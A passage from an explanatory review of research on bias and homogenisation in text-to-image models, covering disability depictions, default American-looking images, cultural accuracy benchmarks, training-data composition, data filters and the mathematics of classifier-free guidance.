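Image generators can reduce the broad category of disability to wheelchair use. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) tested 17 models with 352 prompts, which varied the setting and the activity, and collected 119,680 pictures. Some prompts named no disability, some said only "disabled" or "impaired", and others named a condition such as blindness or deafness. In every model, "disabled" mostly produced pictures of wheelchairs, although figures cited in the paper show that cognitive problems affect more adults in the United States than mobility problems do (13.8 per cent compared with 12.2 per cent).

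The people also looked older when the prompt named a disability. Old white women appeared about eight times as often on average as in pictures from prompts that named no disability, and nearly 20 times as often for "mobility impaired". Young white women appeared less than half as often. Some shift is realistic because disability becomes more common with age. But Lichtenberg and colleagues compared the pictures with other generated pictures, not with a census, so their results can't show how much of the shift is exaggeration.

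The images also varied less whenever a prompt named a disability. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding almost any word to a prompt narrows the range of images. "A disabled person" should be compared with something like "a tall person", as well as with "a person". The wheelchair result doesn't have this problem, because "disabled" doesn't specify a kind of disability, yet the models nearly always draw a wheelchair.

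Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result using a different method in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*. They generated 100 pictures of "a person with a disability" with each of two models, Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3, and measured how closely these resembled pictures of people who were blind, deaf or had a mobility impairment. Both models' pictures most resembled those of people with a mobility impairment, but the skew was weaker in DALL-E 3. This suggests that the default can be less extreme, but it doesn't show why, because the models differ in many ways besides their safeguards.

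In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues tested which model portrayed mental disorders more negatively. Software rated Stable Diffusion XL as more negative, but human judges chose DALL-E 3, whose scenes had more detail and atmosphere. This disagreement is a reason for caution about automatic measurement, and an audit that used either method alone would have missed it.

### Newer models and the default style

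If generators were steadily narrowing, newer versions should show less variety than older ones. The evidence on this is mixed, and most of it concerns objects. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) separated what a model draws by default from what it can draw on request. They listed the forms that each of 30 everyday objects, such as tables, birds and aeroplanes, could take, then compared pictures from plain prompts ("a table in a living room") with pictures from prompts that named a form ("a metal table").

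On a measure of default variety, where 1 means that all the listed forms are equally prominent, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.815, the much larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.799 and FLUX.1 scored 0.785. By default, for example, tables were wooden and aeroplanes carried passengers. On a measure of drawing a requested form, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.299, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.374 and FLUX.1 scored 0.326. The newer models were slightly less varied by default but better at following instructions. The fall in default variety is small, and equal shares are an odd ideal for tables, since most real tables are wooden. All the models still tended to put pillows on a bed when the prompt asked for a bed without them.

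*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found progress instead. People saw two sets of eight pictures of the same thing, such as apples, and judged which set varied more in a named feature, such as colour. Across 24,591 judgements of five models, two of the newer ones, Google's Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1, were significantly better than the others or at least no worse. The older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did not outperform any of the others. These findings don't strictly contradict the other result, since the two studies compared different models and only one of them gave higher scores for equal shares. But they do rule out the idea that every new model is narrower than the last.

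The same study tested how well people judge variety, using sets of pictures whose variety was known in advance. For sets of four pictures, raters who did not know which feature to compare gave the right answer only 30 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when Albuquerque and colleagues named the feature. General impressions that generated pictures look alike, like those in the Jyväskylä survey, are therefore poor evidence unless somebody specifies what is supposed to be the same.

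The most direct evidence on style is a master's thesis, *Quantifying Stylistic Convergence in Stable Diffusion Models*. It compares versions 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3.5 using five controlled sets of prompts and three automatic measures of visual similarity. The early versions had only a weak style of their own, while the later ones had a more recognisable default look, particularly when the prompt gave little guidance. This look was strongest in XL and sometimes weaker in 3.5.

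The thesis also compares pictures that users made and shared, which showed the opposite trend. Pictures from models based on XL were more varied in style than those from models based on version 1.5. Users wrote their own prompts and often used versions that other people had retrained for particular styles, so the community's pictures became more varied even though the original model had a stronger default.

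## Experiments that compare countries and cultures

Researchers who compare countries measure three things: which country the pictures resemble when the prompt names none, how accurately a model draws a country that the prompt does name, and how much variety it shows within that country. Complaints about "Western bias" often merge the three, but a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it could draw American weddings by default and still draw a convincing Indian wedding on request. It could also draw convincing Indian weddings that all look the same.

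### When the prompt names no country

*Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested five downloadable models on China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. The models were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1. The prompts covered 36 subjects, from houses and staple foods to farmers and brides, in the form "Farmer in Kenya, photorealistic". Some versions added "traditional" or "modern", and others left the country out.

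To compare countries, the researchers had a program sort each model's pictures into groups that looked alike, much as the audit of values grouped descriptions, and calculated what share of each country's pictures fell into each group. A longer version of the paper, Seo, Ismaila and colleagues (2025), *Exposing Blindspots*, gives the formula for how close two countries are:

closeness = 2 · C · (1 − D) / (C + 1 − D)

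C is the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares, which is high when the same groups are common in both. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which grows as the two lists differ more. Countries with identical shares score 1, and countries with no group in common score 0.

Averaged over the five models, pictures of the United States and pictures from prompts that named no country scored 0.892, the highest of any pair. China and Korea scored 0.888, and Kenya and Nigeria 0.864. In examples from two models, the brides, chefs and farmers looked almost the same whether or not the prompt mentioned the United States. In all five models, pictures of the United States and pictures with no named country also leaned towards a modern look, while pictures of the other countries showed no consistent lean. On this evidence, the United States is the least marked of the six countries, meaning that its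 treatment departs least from the treatment given when no place is named.

The result is consistent across models, but it doesn't show that the default is specifically American. The margins of error for the three leading pairs overlap almost completely, so the default pictures resembled the American ones about as much as the Chinese pictures resembled the Korean ones. The United States was also the only Western country in the test, so a default that looked Canadian or German would probably have been classed as American. The 2025 version's abstract called the default "Global-North" and the 2026 version calls it "U.S.-like", but a test of six countries can't show which description is better. Indian pictures were also often close to both the American and the default ones. *Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier research in which most prompts without a country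 defaulted to the United States or India.

None of the five models comes from an American company. HiDream, Qwen-Image and NextStep are Chinese, Stable Diffusion is British and FLUX is German. The developers' nationality therefore doesn't explain the American look. English-language material on the web is a more likely cause, and the English prompts may have contributed, but Seo and colleagues varied neither.

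### Editing the picture afterwards

A user who gets an American-looking picture can ask the system to change it. Seo and colleagues tested such requests by telling editing models five times in a row to make a picture represent a certain subject in a certain country. Reviewers from that country saw the original beside the versions after one, three and five edits, and scored each from 1 to 5 for image quality and cultural representation.

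The average of the two scores fell sharply in all six countries, while CLIPScore, a standard automatic measure of how well a picture fits its prompt, stayed level or rose slightly. Because the average combines quality with culture, some of the fall may reflect image quality lost through repeated editing. The scores for the American pictures fell too. A second automatic measure, which uses yes-or-no questions about the picture and facts from Wikipedia, agreed with the reviewers more closely. It matched their choice of best version 73.8 per cent of the time and of worst version 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four versions.

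In another test, two editing models had to change a picture to the style of another country. They tended to change the colours or add a flag and leave the clothes, buildings and signs mostly unchanged. When the target was an African or Asian country, people often kept their original skin colour. These edits also often looked like paintings, while pictures edited towards the United States stayed photographic. This is flattening, the reduction of a culture to a few markers that appear whatever the subject. Seo and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not count them, so the test doesn't show how often flattening happens.

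### When the prompt names a country

Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CULTURALFRAMES*, asked whether generated pictures met the expectations of people who know the culture. They took statements about customs in ten countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, and used GPT-4o to turn them into short prompts about greetings, etiquette, family, religion and important dates. Local people vetted the prompts, leaving 983. Four models generated 3,637 pictures: FLUX.1 dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Google's Imagen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Image. Three people from the relevant country rated each picture.

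Some of the expectations were explicit (stated in the prompt) and others were implicit. A picture of a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding showed the couple but no priest or sacred fire. In another, a Shanghai family ate Peking duck with forks and spoons. In a third, a Polish father took the Christmas carp out of the bathtub, as the prompt specified, but he was dressed as Santa Claus and there was snow in the bathroom.

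Raters gave less than full marks for fit with the prompt in 44 per cent of cases. The failure rates in the abstract, 68 per cent for explicit expectations and 49 per cent for implicit ones, are easy to misread because they are shares of that 44 per cent. Across all cases, raters reported an explicit failure in about 30 per cent and an implicit one in about 22 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, average fit was 0.85 for GPT-Image, 0.79 for Imagen 3, 0.66 for Stable Diffusion and 0.63 for FLUX. Imagen 3's average covers fewer prompts because it refused 290, mostly under rules about depicting children.

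In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of the complaints concerned something the prompt had stated. In India, China and South Africa, roughly half did. Raters in Japan and Iran complained mainly about things the prompt had left unstated, such as missing rituals or the wrong dress. Nayak and colleagues conclude that models increasingly miss implicit expectations in Asia and the Middle East. But these figures are shares of complaints, so a country's implicit share also rises when a model makes fewer explicit mistakes there. Raters in Asian countries also tended to give lower marks on several criteria, including image quality, so part of the difference may come from the raters.

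Kannen and colleagues had tested named countries a year earlier with CUBE, a benchmark of prompts for 1,000 particular dishes, landmarks and kinds of art or clothing from eight countries. Raters decided whether the thing shown came from their country and then scored how well it matched the description, from 1 to 5. Both models tested are now old. These are the averages for the stronger one, Google's Imagen 2.

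| | Food | Landmarks | Art and clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| United States | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| India | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Italy | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Turkey | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Japan | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Brazil | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Nigeria | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Kannen and colleagues stress the low scores of Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria. These countries did score low on average, but Indian and Turkish landmarks scored a full point higher than Italian ones, and Japan scored about as low as Brazil and Nigeria.

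*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) looked at 300 less famous foods, festivals, buildings and other items from 64 countries. One was banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. A model drew a bank when the prompt gave only the name, and a man when the prompt added "Ghana". When the prompt said that banku was a dumpling, the model drew a dumpling, but a Ghanaian rater thought it looked generic.

People from each country rated pictures by three of the models on a scale of 1 to 5 for how likely one would be to find such an image there. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, averaged 2.72, FLUX.1 dev 2.81 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 2.99. In general comparisons of picture quality, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 93 per cent of the time. Years of progress in picture quality had therefore raised this measure of cultural fit by about a quarter of a point. GPT-Image's lead in the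 CULTURALFRAMES ratings suggests that accuracy can improve faster, at least for better-known customs.

### Whether automatic scores can replace raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers mostly rely on automatic scores. Nayak and colleagues compared several of these scores with their human ratings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. UnifiedReward, a reward model, had the highest correlation for how well images fit the prompt, at 0.31. VIEScore, which has GPT-4o judge the image and explain its judgment, reached 0.30. Every score did worse on image quality, and one built to measure it had a correlation near zero.

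These numbers are low, but the raters' scores correlated with one another at only 0.38, so the best automatic scores came fairly close to what anyone could expect. VIEScore's explanations, however, matched the raters' own poorly. Nayak and colleagues found an average match of 2.19 out of 5, which rose only to 2.37 when GPT-4o was given the raters' guidelines. A developer could therefore get a usable ranking from such a tool but be misled about what to fix.

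Rege and colleagues found similar limits. No automatic score they tried correlated with human judgements above about 0.5, even when real photographs were available for comparison. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, used as a judge, counted Chinese details in favour of a picture of the Korean festival Chuseok.

Human ratings of accuracy also have a weakness, and it matters more for homogenisation. When raters judge whether a picture meets their expectations, or how likely they are to find it in a country, typical pictures score higher. A model that drew the same accurate temple wedding every time would score very well.

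### Variety within a country

CUBE has a separate measure for variety. Kannen and colleagues generate eight pictures from one open prompt, match each to the most similar item in a catalogue of about 300,000 dishes, landmarks and artworks, and calculate a Vendi score, a more general form of breadth:

Vendi score = exp( log(λ₁^*q* + λ₂^*q* + …) / (1 − *q*) )

The λs are the eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, of a table that records how similar each picture is to every other. If the table records only whether two pictures show the same dish, the λs are the shares of pictures showing each dish. The number *q* controls how much rare items count, and at *q* = 2 the formula gives the same breadth measure used in the audit of values. Kannen and colleagues divide the score by the number of pictures and multiply it by the pictures' average quality rating from a reward model, so the result lies between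 0 and 1.

The method works for prompts that name a country, such as "image of Nigerian dish", and one model's pictures for that prompt showed little of the country's cooking. But the main results come from prompts that name no country, so they describe variety between cultures. They date from 2024 and cover four models, including Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, that newer systems have long since overtaken. Before the adjustment for quality, eight pictures of food by Imagen 2 covered the equivalent of 4.7 countries. Eight artworks by Stable Diffusion XL covered the equivalent of only 1.1 continents.

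With the adjustment, no model scored above 0.24, and Kannen and colleagues concluded that all were far from the maximum of 1. Much of that gap comes from the reward model's low quality scores, which averaged 0.21 to 0.34, so the unadjusted scores are the better guide to variety. Imagen 2's food pictures, for example, scored 0.91 for showing different dishes before the adjustment and 0.24 after it.

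In a later test, Nayak and colleagues had FLUX.1 dev draw four pictures for each prompt, and the average Vendi score was 1.5. They also checked 20 prompts where raters had found a cultural mistake, and in every case at least three of the four pictures contained it. The Vendi score is harder to interpret than the repeated mistakes, because the prompts described particular scenes and four photographs of one ceremony would also look alike.

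*GeoDiv* (2026) compares generated images with GeoDE, a collection of real photographs. The photographs of houses in Nigeria were balanced between countryside, suburbs and cities, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a version of Stable Diffusion 3 drew mostly rural houses, and FLUX.1 drew mostly suburban ones. For cars in Indonesia, all three models produced more variety than the photographs, scoring 0.85, 0.71 and 0.54 against 0.49, although FLUX.1 favoured well-off suburbs as the setting. These are only two examples, but like the pictures of patients, they include both too little variety and too much.

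High variety can also mean that a model has not learned what an item looks like. When prompted for banku, such a model might draw a bank, a man and a dumpling, a varied set that is mostly wrong. Rege and colleagues found that the more a model's pictures of an item changed as the prompt gave more detail, the lower people rated them, with correlations of about −0.2 to −0.3 for the two newer models. CUBE's variety score had almost no relation to the ratings. Raters judged single pictures and couldn't see variety, so this result doesn't count against the score, but it confirms that accuracy and variety need separate tests.

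### France, Germany and the flag

In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, Zhao and Liu (2025) tested whether image generators treat Western countries alike, as the term "Western bias" suggests. In September and October 2025, they had GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and Google's Nano Banana each draw 11 subjects, such as women, students, festivals and cities, in each of 12 countries, which gave 396 pictures. The study built on Edward Said's *Orientalism*, which argued that Western writers portrayed the East as exotic and stuck in the past. Zhao and Liu therefore counted political symbols, such as flags and government buildings, and cultural ones, such as ethnic dress and religious architecture. Four vision-language models coded the pictures, and two experts checked 67 of them.

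The seven non-Western countries averaged 4.02 cultural symbols per picture, compared with 2.87 for the five Western ones. But France and Germany resembled South Korea more than they resembled the United States. The table gives averages for nine of the countries. The flag score runs from 0 to 4, and the overall index is positive when political symbols dominate.

| | Cultural symbols | Flag score | Overall index |
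|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.92 | 2.13 | +0.17 |
| United Kingdom | 3.17 | 1.84 | +0.02 |
| Australia | 2.00 | 0.67 | −0.24 |
| Brazil | 3.08 | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| France | 3.73 | 0.32 | −0.44 |
| South Korea | 3.43 | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| Germany | 3.55 | 0.20 | −0.49 |
| Japan | 4.54 | 0.02 | −0.58 |
| Egypt | 4.67 | 0.00 | −0.64 |

Zhao and Liu conclude that "English-language centrism" has replaced the old divide between West and East, with the United States and Britain on one side and everyone else on the other. They noticed this split after seeing the data, so it is a hypothesis for another study to test. Australia doesn't fit the pattern, and each country's figures are based on only 33 pictures.

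The index also depends heavily on flags. It adds points for a flag, as a sign of sovereignty, and subtracts points for the lack of one, as a sign of exoticism. A thoroughly modern picture with no flag or other symbols would score −0.30, so Australia's −0.24 can't mean that the models made Australia exotic. Flags account for about half of the gap between the United States and Germany, and some of that gap may be accurate, since Americans do display their flag a great deal.

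The tests for single subjects also seem to overstate the certainty of their results. The test for festivals, which showed the largest gap, lists 60 Western and 84 non-Western pictures, but the design produced only 15 and 21. Both figures are four times the actual number, which suggests that the analysis counted each picture once for each of the four coding models. The simple counts of cultural symbols are more trustworthy. In these counts, Britain is slightly above Brazil and France is well above both, which supports the modest claim that image models also draw European countries through their traditions. For cities, the overall index was nearly the same for Western and non-Western countries.

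### Systems made in China and the United States

If American companies caused narrow defaults, we might expect Chinese products to offer an alternative. In *Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI*, He and Wang (2026) compared three American products (ChatGPT Images 2.0, Midjourney V7 and Google's Nano Banana 2) with three Chinese ones (ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite, Alibaba's Wan 2.6 and Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0) on 10 May 2026. Each product generated ten pictures for each of 20 prompts about people playing video games, 1,200 pictures in all.

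Both groups' images showed much the same kind of person. Of the players shown, 94.4 per cent were young adults, 88.2 per cent played alone and 76.1 per cent were male. Prompts that specified no gender produced men 81.4 per cent of the time.

The Chinese products were narrower on gender, with women in 13.6 per cent of their pictures, compared with 34.0 per cent for the American products. Two of the 20 prompts asked for a woman. If the products followed those two, women appeared in only about one in 25 of the other Chinese pictures and roughly a quarter of the other American ones. The Chinese products also drew more overweight players, 28.4 per cent compared with 18.8 per cent, and used cartoon styles less. Only one prompt asked for an overweight player, so both groups drew them far more often than requested. The products that Wiegand and colleagues tested drew almost no overweight patients,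 so the default body evidently changes with the stereotype of the subject.

He and Wang warn against reading these differences as differences between Chinese and American culture. Several prompts described stereotypes, such as a young man who stays in his basement. The Chinese products apparently received the prompts in Chinese and the American ones in English, so the study can't separate the effect of language from that of the maker. The apps may also have rewritten the prompts, which can add national stereotypes. The study didn't record ethnicity, so it can't show which country or people each product shows by default. Its clearest result is that the Chinese and American products, though made by separate industries, produced nearly the same image of a young man alone with a screen.

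### Whether the default is Western

When an English prompt names no country, the evidence best supports describing the pictures as similar to those the same models produce for the United States. Calling them "Western" goes beyond that evidence, because Seo and colleagues tested no other Western country, and the pictures of France and Germany suggest that some of the others would not have matched. It is also unclear whether the pictures still look American when the prompt is in Chinese, Hindi or Portuguese.

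Accuracy follows a different pattern. The United States and France did well in CUBE, but India scored higher than Italy on landmarks and food. In the study by Nayak and colleagues, Imagen 3's pictures of Asian countries formed distinct groups, while those of other regions overlapped, and raters in Europe and South America struggled to find anything specific to their own country. A Japanese user may therefore get pictures with too many markers of Japan, while a Polish user may get pictures with too few of Poland.

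Image generators can depict even the default country unrealistically. American raters gave Imagen 2's pictures of American art and clothing 1.3 out of 5 for realism, the lowest score the model received from any of the eight countries in that category.

### What a country label leaves out

All these experiments use nationality as a proxy for culture, and most of the researchers admit that this is crude. Seo and colleagues point to China's many recognised minorities and to the regional and immigrant diversity of the United States. A model could draw every Chinese wedding as a Han Chinese wedding and still score well with most Chinese raters, since most of them are Han.

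The choice of raters can make this worse. Nayak and colleagues' raters counted as knowledgeable about a country only if they were citizens who were born there and had spent most of their childhood there. This rule excludes every immigrant, a serious omission in a country like Canada. Even so, Canadian raters complained that the pictures lacked Indigenous people and didn't show the country's real mix of inhabitants.

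Even within a small country, the mistakes people notice can depend on their region. *Back to the Communities* (2025) had people judge pictures of their own countries. French-speaking Swiss participants missed a mistake that others in the Swiss group noticed, perhaps because they knew less about central Switzerland. Averaging the Swiss ratings would hide both the mistake and the disagreement.

Narrowing by class is easy to overlook because a picture of a wealthy scene can be accurate. Some Nigerian houses are in comfortable suburbs, so a rater who sees only one picture of such a house has no reason to object. The narrowing appears only across many pictures. In *GeoDiv*, one model tended to show suburbs and two others the countryside, and both defaults leave out Nigerians who live in city flats.

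Customs also change, and the experiments capture this only roughly. Seo and colleagues usefully separate "traditional" from "modern" prompts, but two labels can't distinguish the Korea of 1990 from the Korea of today. Benchmarks built from written descriptions of customs can miss change too. The Cultural Atlas notes that many younger Iranians have withdrawn from religion, yet the prompts that GPT-4o wrote from that passage describe a family praying at home and an old man in a mosque, so even a model that drew both perfectly would not show the change.

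Attempts to correct models can repeat the same errors. *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) describes a way to steer a model towards the culture of a named country, using pictures sorted by country. It warns that stronger steering may amplify stereotypes, and that images that represent a country more faithfully may still misrepresent some of its communities.

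## Tests of training data, guidance and taste scores

An audit can show that a model repeatedly draws the same suited man, but not why. The cause could be the training pictures, the filters that selected them, guidance, or later tuning towards human taste. The best way to find out is an ablation, which changes only one stage. But training an image model is expensive, so researchers have done few ablations of the early stages and more often compare the training pictures with the generated ones.

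### What the training pictures contain

Developers now disclose little about their training sets, so most of the evidence comes from open collections. The best known is LAION, a non-profit's collection of billions of web pictures with their captions. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on it.

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) traced the countries shown in three such collections. They took English captions containing any of 20 common words, such as "house" or "flag", and had a language model find place names and match them to countries using a geographical database. They discarded pictures that didn't show the object named by the word. In a check on 5,000 web captions, 91 per cent of the countries the method assigned were correct, and it found 93 per cent of the countries it should have.

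The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0 per cent of the pictures with a known country, while all of Africa accounted for 3.8 per cent and South America for 1.8 per cent. Countries with richer economies tended to have more pictures, with a correlation of 0.82. In LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share was much larger, at 26.4 per cent. This supports the suspicion that English-language training material makes generated pictures look American when a prompt names no country, but Basu and colleagues did not train a model on the Spanish part to test this.

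The method can only place pictures whose captions mention a location. People may be more likely to name the place when it seems unusual to their readers, writing "house" for one in Ohio and "house in Lagos" for one in Nigeria. If so, the true American share is higher than the measured one, and the model learns to associate the word "house" on its own with American houses.

Having more pictures of a country doesn't guarantee a varied view of it. Basu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the number of pictures a country had and how varied those pictures were. They also had Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early version, draw named countries. The results looked realistic but covered a much narrower range than real photographs.

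Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent sex and ethnicity of about 200 million human figures in one LAION collection. The software labelled about 42 per cent as men and 35 per cent as women. It labelled about 28 per cent as white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, but for more than half of the figures it could not assign an ethnicity. These labels are rough, since even two human annotators agreed only moderately on ethnicity. Some associations were still strong. Among pictures whose captions contained words about crime, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was three times its usual level, and the share who looked white was 22 per cent lower than usual.

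Girrbach and colleagues then tested how closely a model's pictures match its training data. For each of thousands of words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in the training pictures with the share in 100 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. Words with more women in their training pictures usually had more women in their generated pictures too. A straight-line fit between the two shares accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation between words.

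The 64 per cent figure measures how closely the model's bias follows a straight-line relationship with bias in the data, not how much of the bias the data cause. A model that doubled every imbalance in its data would score 100 per cent, even though the model itself had added half of the bias. Stable Diffusion was also trained on a different LAION collection, which Girrbach and colleagues expected to be similar. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions linked these words to people who didn't look white.

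### Whether models exaggerate their data

An older study, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023), measured exaggeration directly across 62 occupations, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Both models are now outdated, but the method still matters because it exposed a mistake that is easy to repeat.

For each occupation, let *T* be the percentage of women in the training pictures and *G* the percentage in the generated ones. Then

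amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

If women make up 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures and 10 per cent of the generated engineers, their share has gone from 25 points below an even split to 40 points below it, so the amplification is 15 percentage points. Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with up to 500 training pictures. They then repeated the comparison using training pictures whose captions were increasingly similar to the prompts. These are the averages for version 1.4.

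| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state the person's sex | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Any caption, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The apparent exaggeration came largely from a mismatch between the training captions and the prompts. More than half of the captions mentioned the person's sex, and they did so more often when it was unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, 68 per cent of those showing women had captions that mentioned sex, compared with 30 per cent of those showing men. The model therefore learned what a "female mechanic" looks like separately from a "mechanic", and the prompts used only the word "mechanic".

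Some exaggeration remained with both restrictions in place, and it was statistically distinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations where the training and generated pictures leaned in opposite directions, so the averages don't cover every occupation.

Whatever the explanation, a user who types "an engineer" still sees a smaller share of women than the training pictures contain, but the explanation affects which remedy is likely to work. If every caption calls the women "female engineers", adding more pictures of them may not help much, while rewriting the captions could. Seshadri and colleagues suggest making captions more like the prompts people write. Newer models learn largely from machine-written captions, which could remove the imbalance by mentioning sex equally often for women and men, or preserve it by repeating the pattern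 in older captions.

### Filters for explicit pictures and for beauty

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes a true ablation of a data filter. OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with identical settings, one on the full collection and the other on what remained after filters had removed violent and sexual pictures. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full collection drew more men than women, while the one trained on filtered data drew almost only men.

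OpenAI suggested two reasons why the filter might have removed more pictures of women. Web pictures may show women in sexualised ways more often, and the filter may have been biased. The word "woman" became 14 per cent rarer in captions and "man" only 6 per cent rarer, which supported the idea that more pictures of women were removed. The filters discarded about 5 per cent of the collection, and most of the discarded pictures broke no rule, because OpenAI preferred losing harmless pictures to missing harmful ones.

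The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. A classifier estimated whether a picture was more typical of the full collection or the filtered one, and each picture's weight was

weight = P(full | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80 per cent chance of coming from the full collection received a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, as though it appeared four times. This brought both words back to within about 1 per cent of their original frequency. After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had found. OpenAI published no counts of the generated pictures, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the experiment shows that a filter with no rule about women can change how often they appear. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that less selective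 filters for the next model enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against drawing women.

Removing pictures need not make a model worse. OpenAI also trained two models, one on the full collection and one without its near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the pictures. People slightly preferred the pictures from the model trained without near-duplicates, and that model, unlike the other, did not reproduce training pictures when given their captions. OpenAI did not measure whether that model's pictures were more varied.

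Filters for beauty have received less attention, although nearly every recent developer uses one. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores a picture from 1 to 10. The organisation behind LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion pictures that scored at least 4.5 and about 625,000 that scored at least 6.5. The early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on pictures chosen this way.

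Captions that mentioned women were more common in the top set than expected by chance, and captions that mentioned men or gay, lesbian or transgender people were less common. OpenAI's filter had the opposite effect on women. A collection that passed through both kinds of filter might contain a normal number of women but show them in a smaller range of ways, which a simple count would not detect. Captions mentioning Asian or African people were also more likely to reach the top set than captions mentioning Europeans. Taylor and colleagues point out that this may be because captions rarely describe somebody as European or white.

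Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York to see what else it scores highly. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 177 came from the departments of African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian art. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", meaning that the predictor's scores reflect white Western taste.

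The museum scores only partly support that reading. Greek and Roman art had the lowest typical score of any department, although it is familiar to Western taste, and medieval art scored slightly below the department that covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. These departments hold many sculptures, vessels and other objects, and the predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of objects and high scores to flat, realistic pictures. Taylor and colleagues mention this possibility. Whatever the reason for the low scores, a filter based on them could still remove much of the art of cultures that did not paint landscapes in oils.

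The preference for realism is clearer. Among 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art, cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39 per cent of the total but 73 per cent of those that scored 6.5 or more. The predictor gave scores that high to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, but to only one of 762 by Picasso and none of nearly 5,000 abstract paintings.

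Taylor and colleagues traced these tastes to how the predictor was made. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built it alone from three sets of ratings and chose how to combine them by "subjective taste". About 60 per cent of the rated pictures came from an English-language photography contest that had run since 2002. Most of the others were early generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts. The 50 most active raters gave 87.4 per cent of those ratings, and the typical generated image had only one. The contest photographs had about 200 ratings each, and people tended to disagree most about the unconventional ones, but the predictor learned only from the averages.

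This history helps explain the predictor's tastes, but it doesn't show how they affect generated pictures. Measuring that effect would require comparing two models, one trained with the filter and one without. The 6.5 threshold is also far stricter than the one for the larger set, so a model trained on the larger set would have been trained on many of the pictures that the stricter threshold excludes. It isn't known how many current developers use this predictor.

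### How guidance sharpens a mixture

Guidance acts while the model is drawing. Let e(*x*) be the model's estimate of the noise in the unfinished picture *x* without the prompt, and e(*x*, *c*) its estimate with the prompt. The method of Ho and Salimans combines them as follows:

guided estimate = e(*x*) + *w* · [e(*x*, *c*) − e(*x*)]

At *w* = 1 the first estimate cancels out and only the one with the prompt remains. (Ho and Salimans number the strengths from 0 instead of 1.)

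The link to probabilities is that removing the estimated noise moves a picture towards more probable pictures. The estimate without the prompt follows the slope of log p(*x*), and the one with the prompt follows the slope of log p(*x* | *c*). By Bayes' rule,

log p(*x* | *c*) − log p(*x*) = log p(*c* | *x*) − log p(*c*)

The last term is the same for every picture, so the difference between the estimates points towards pictures that fit the prompt better. Adding this difference *w* times gives the slope of log [p(*x*) · p(*c* | *x*)^*w*], which is the weighting given at the start. In the earlier example, raising *w* to 5 changed a 60–40 split to 88–12 and lowered the breadth from 1.9 scenes to 1.3. Early versions of Stable Diffusion usually ran at a higher strength, about 7.5.

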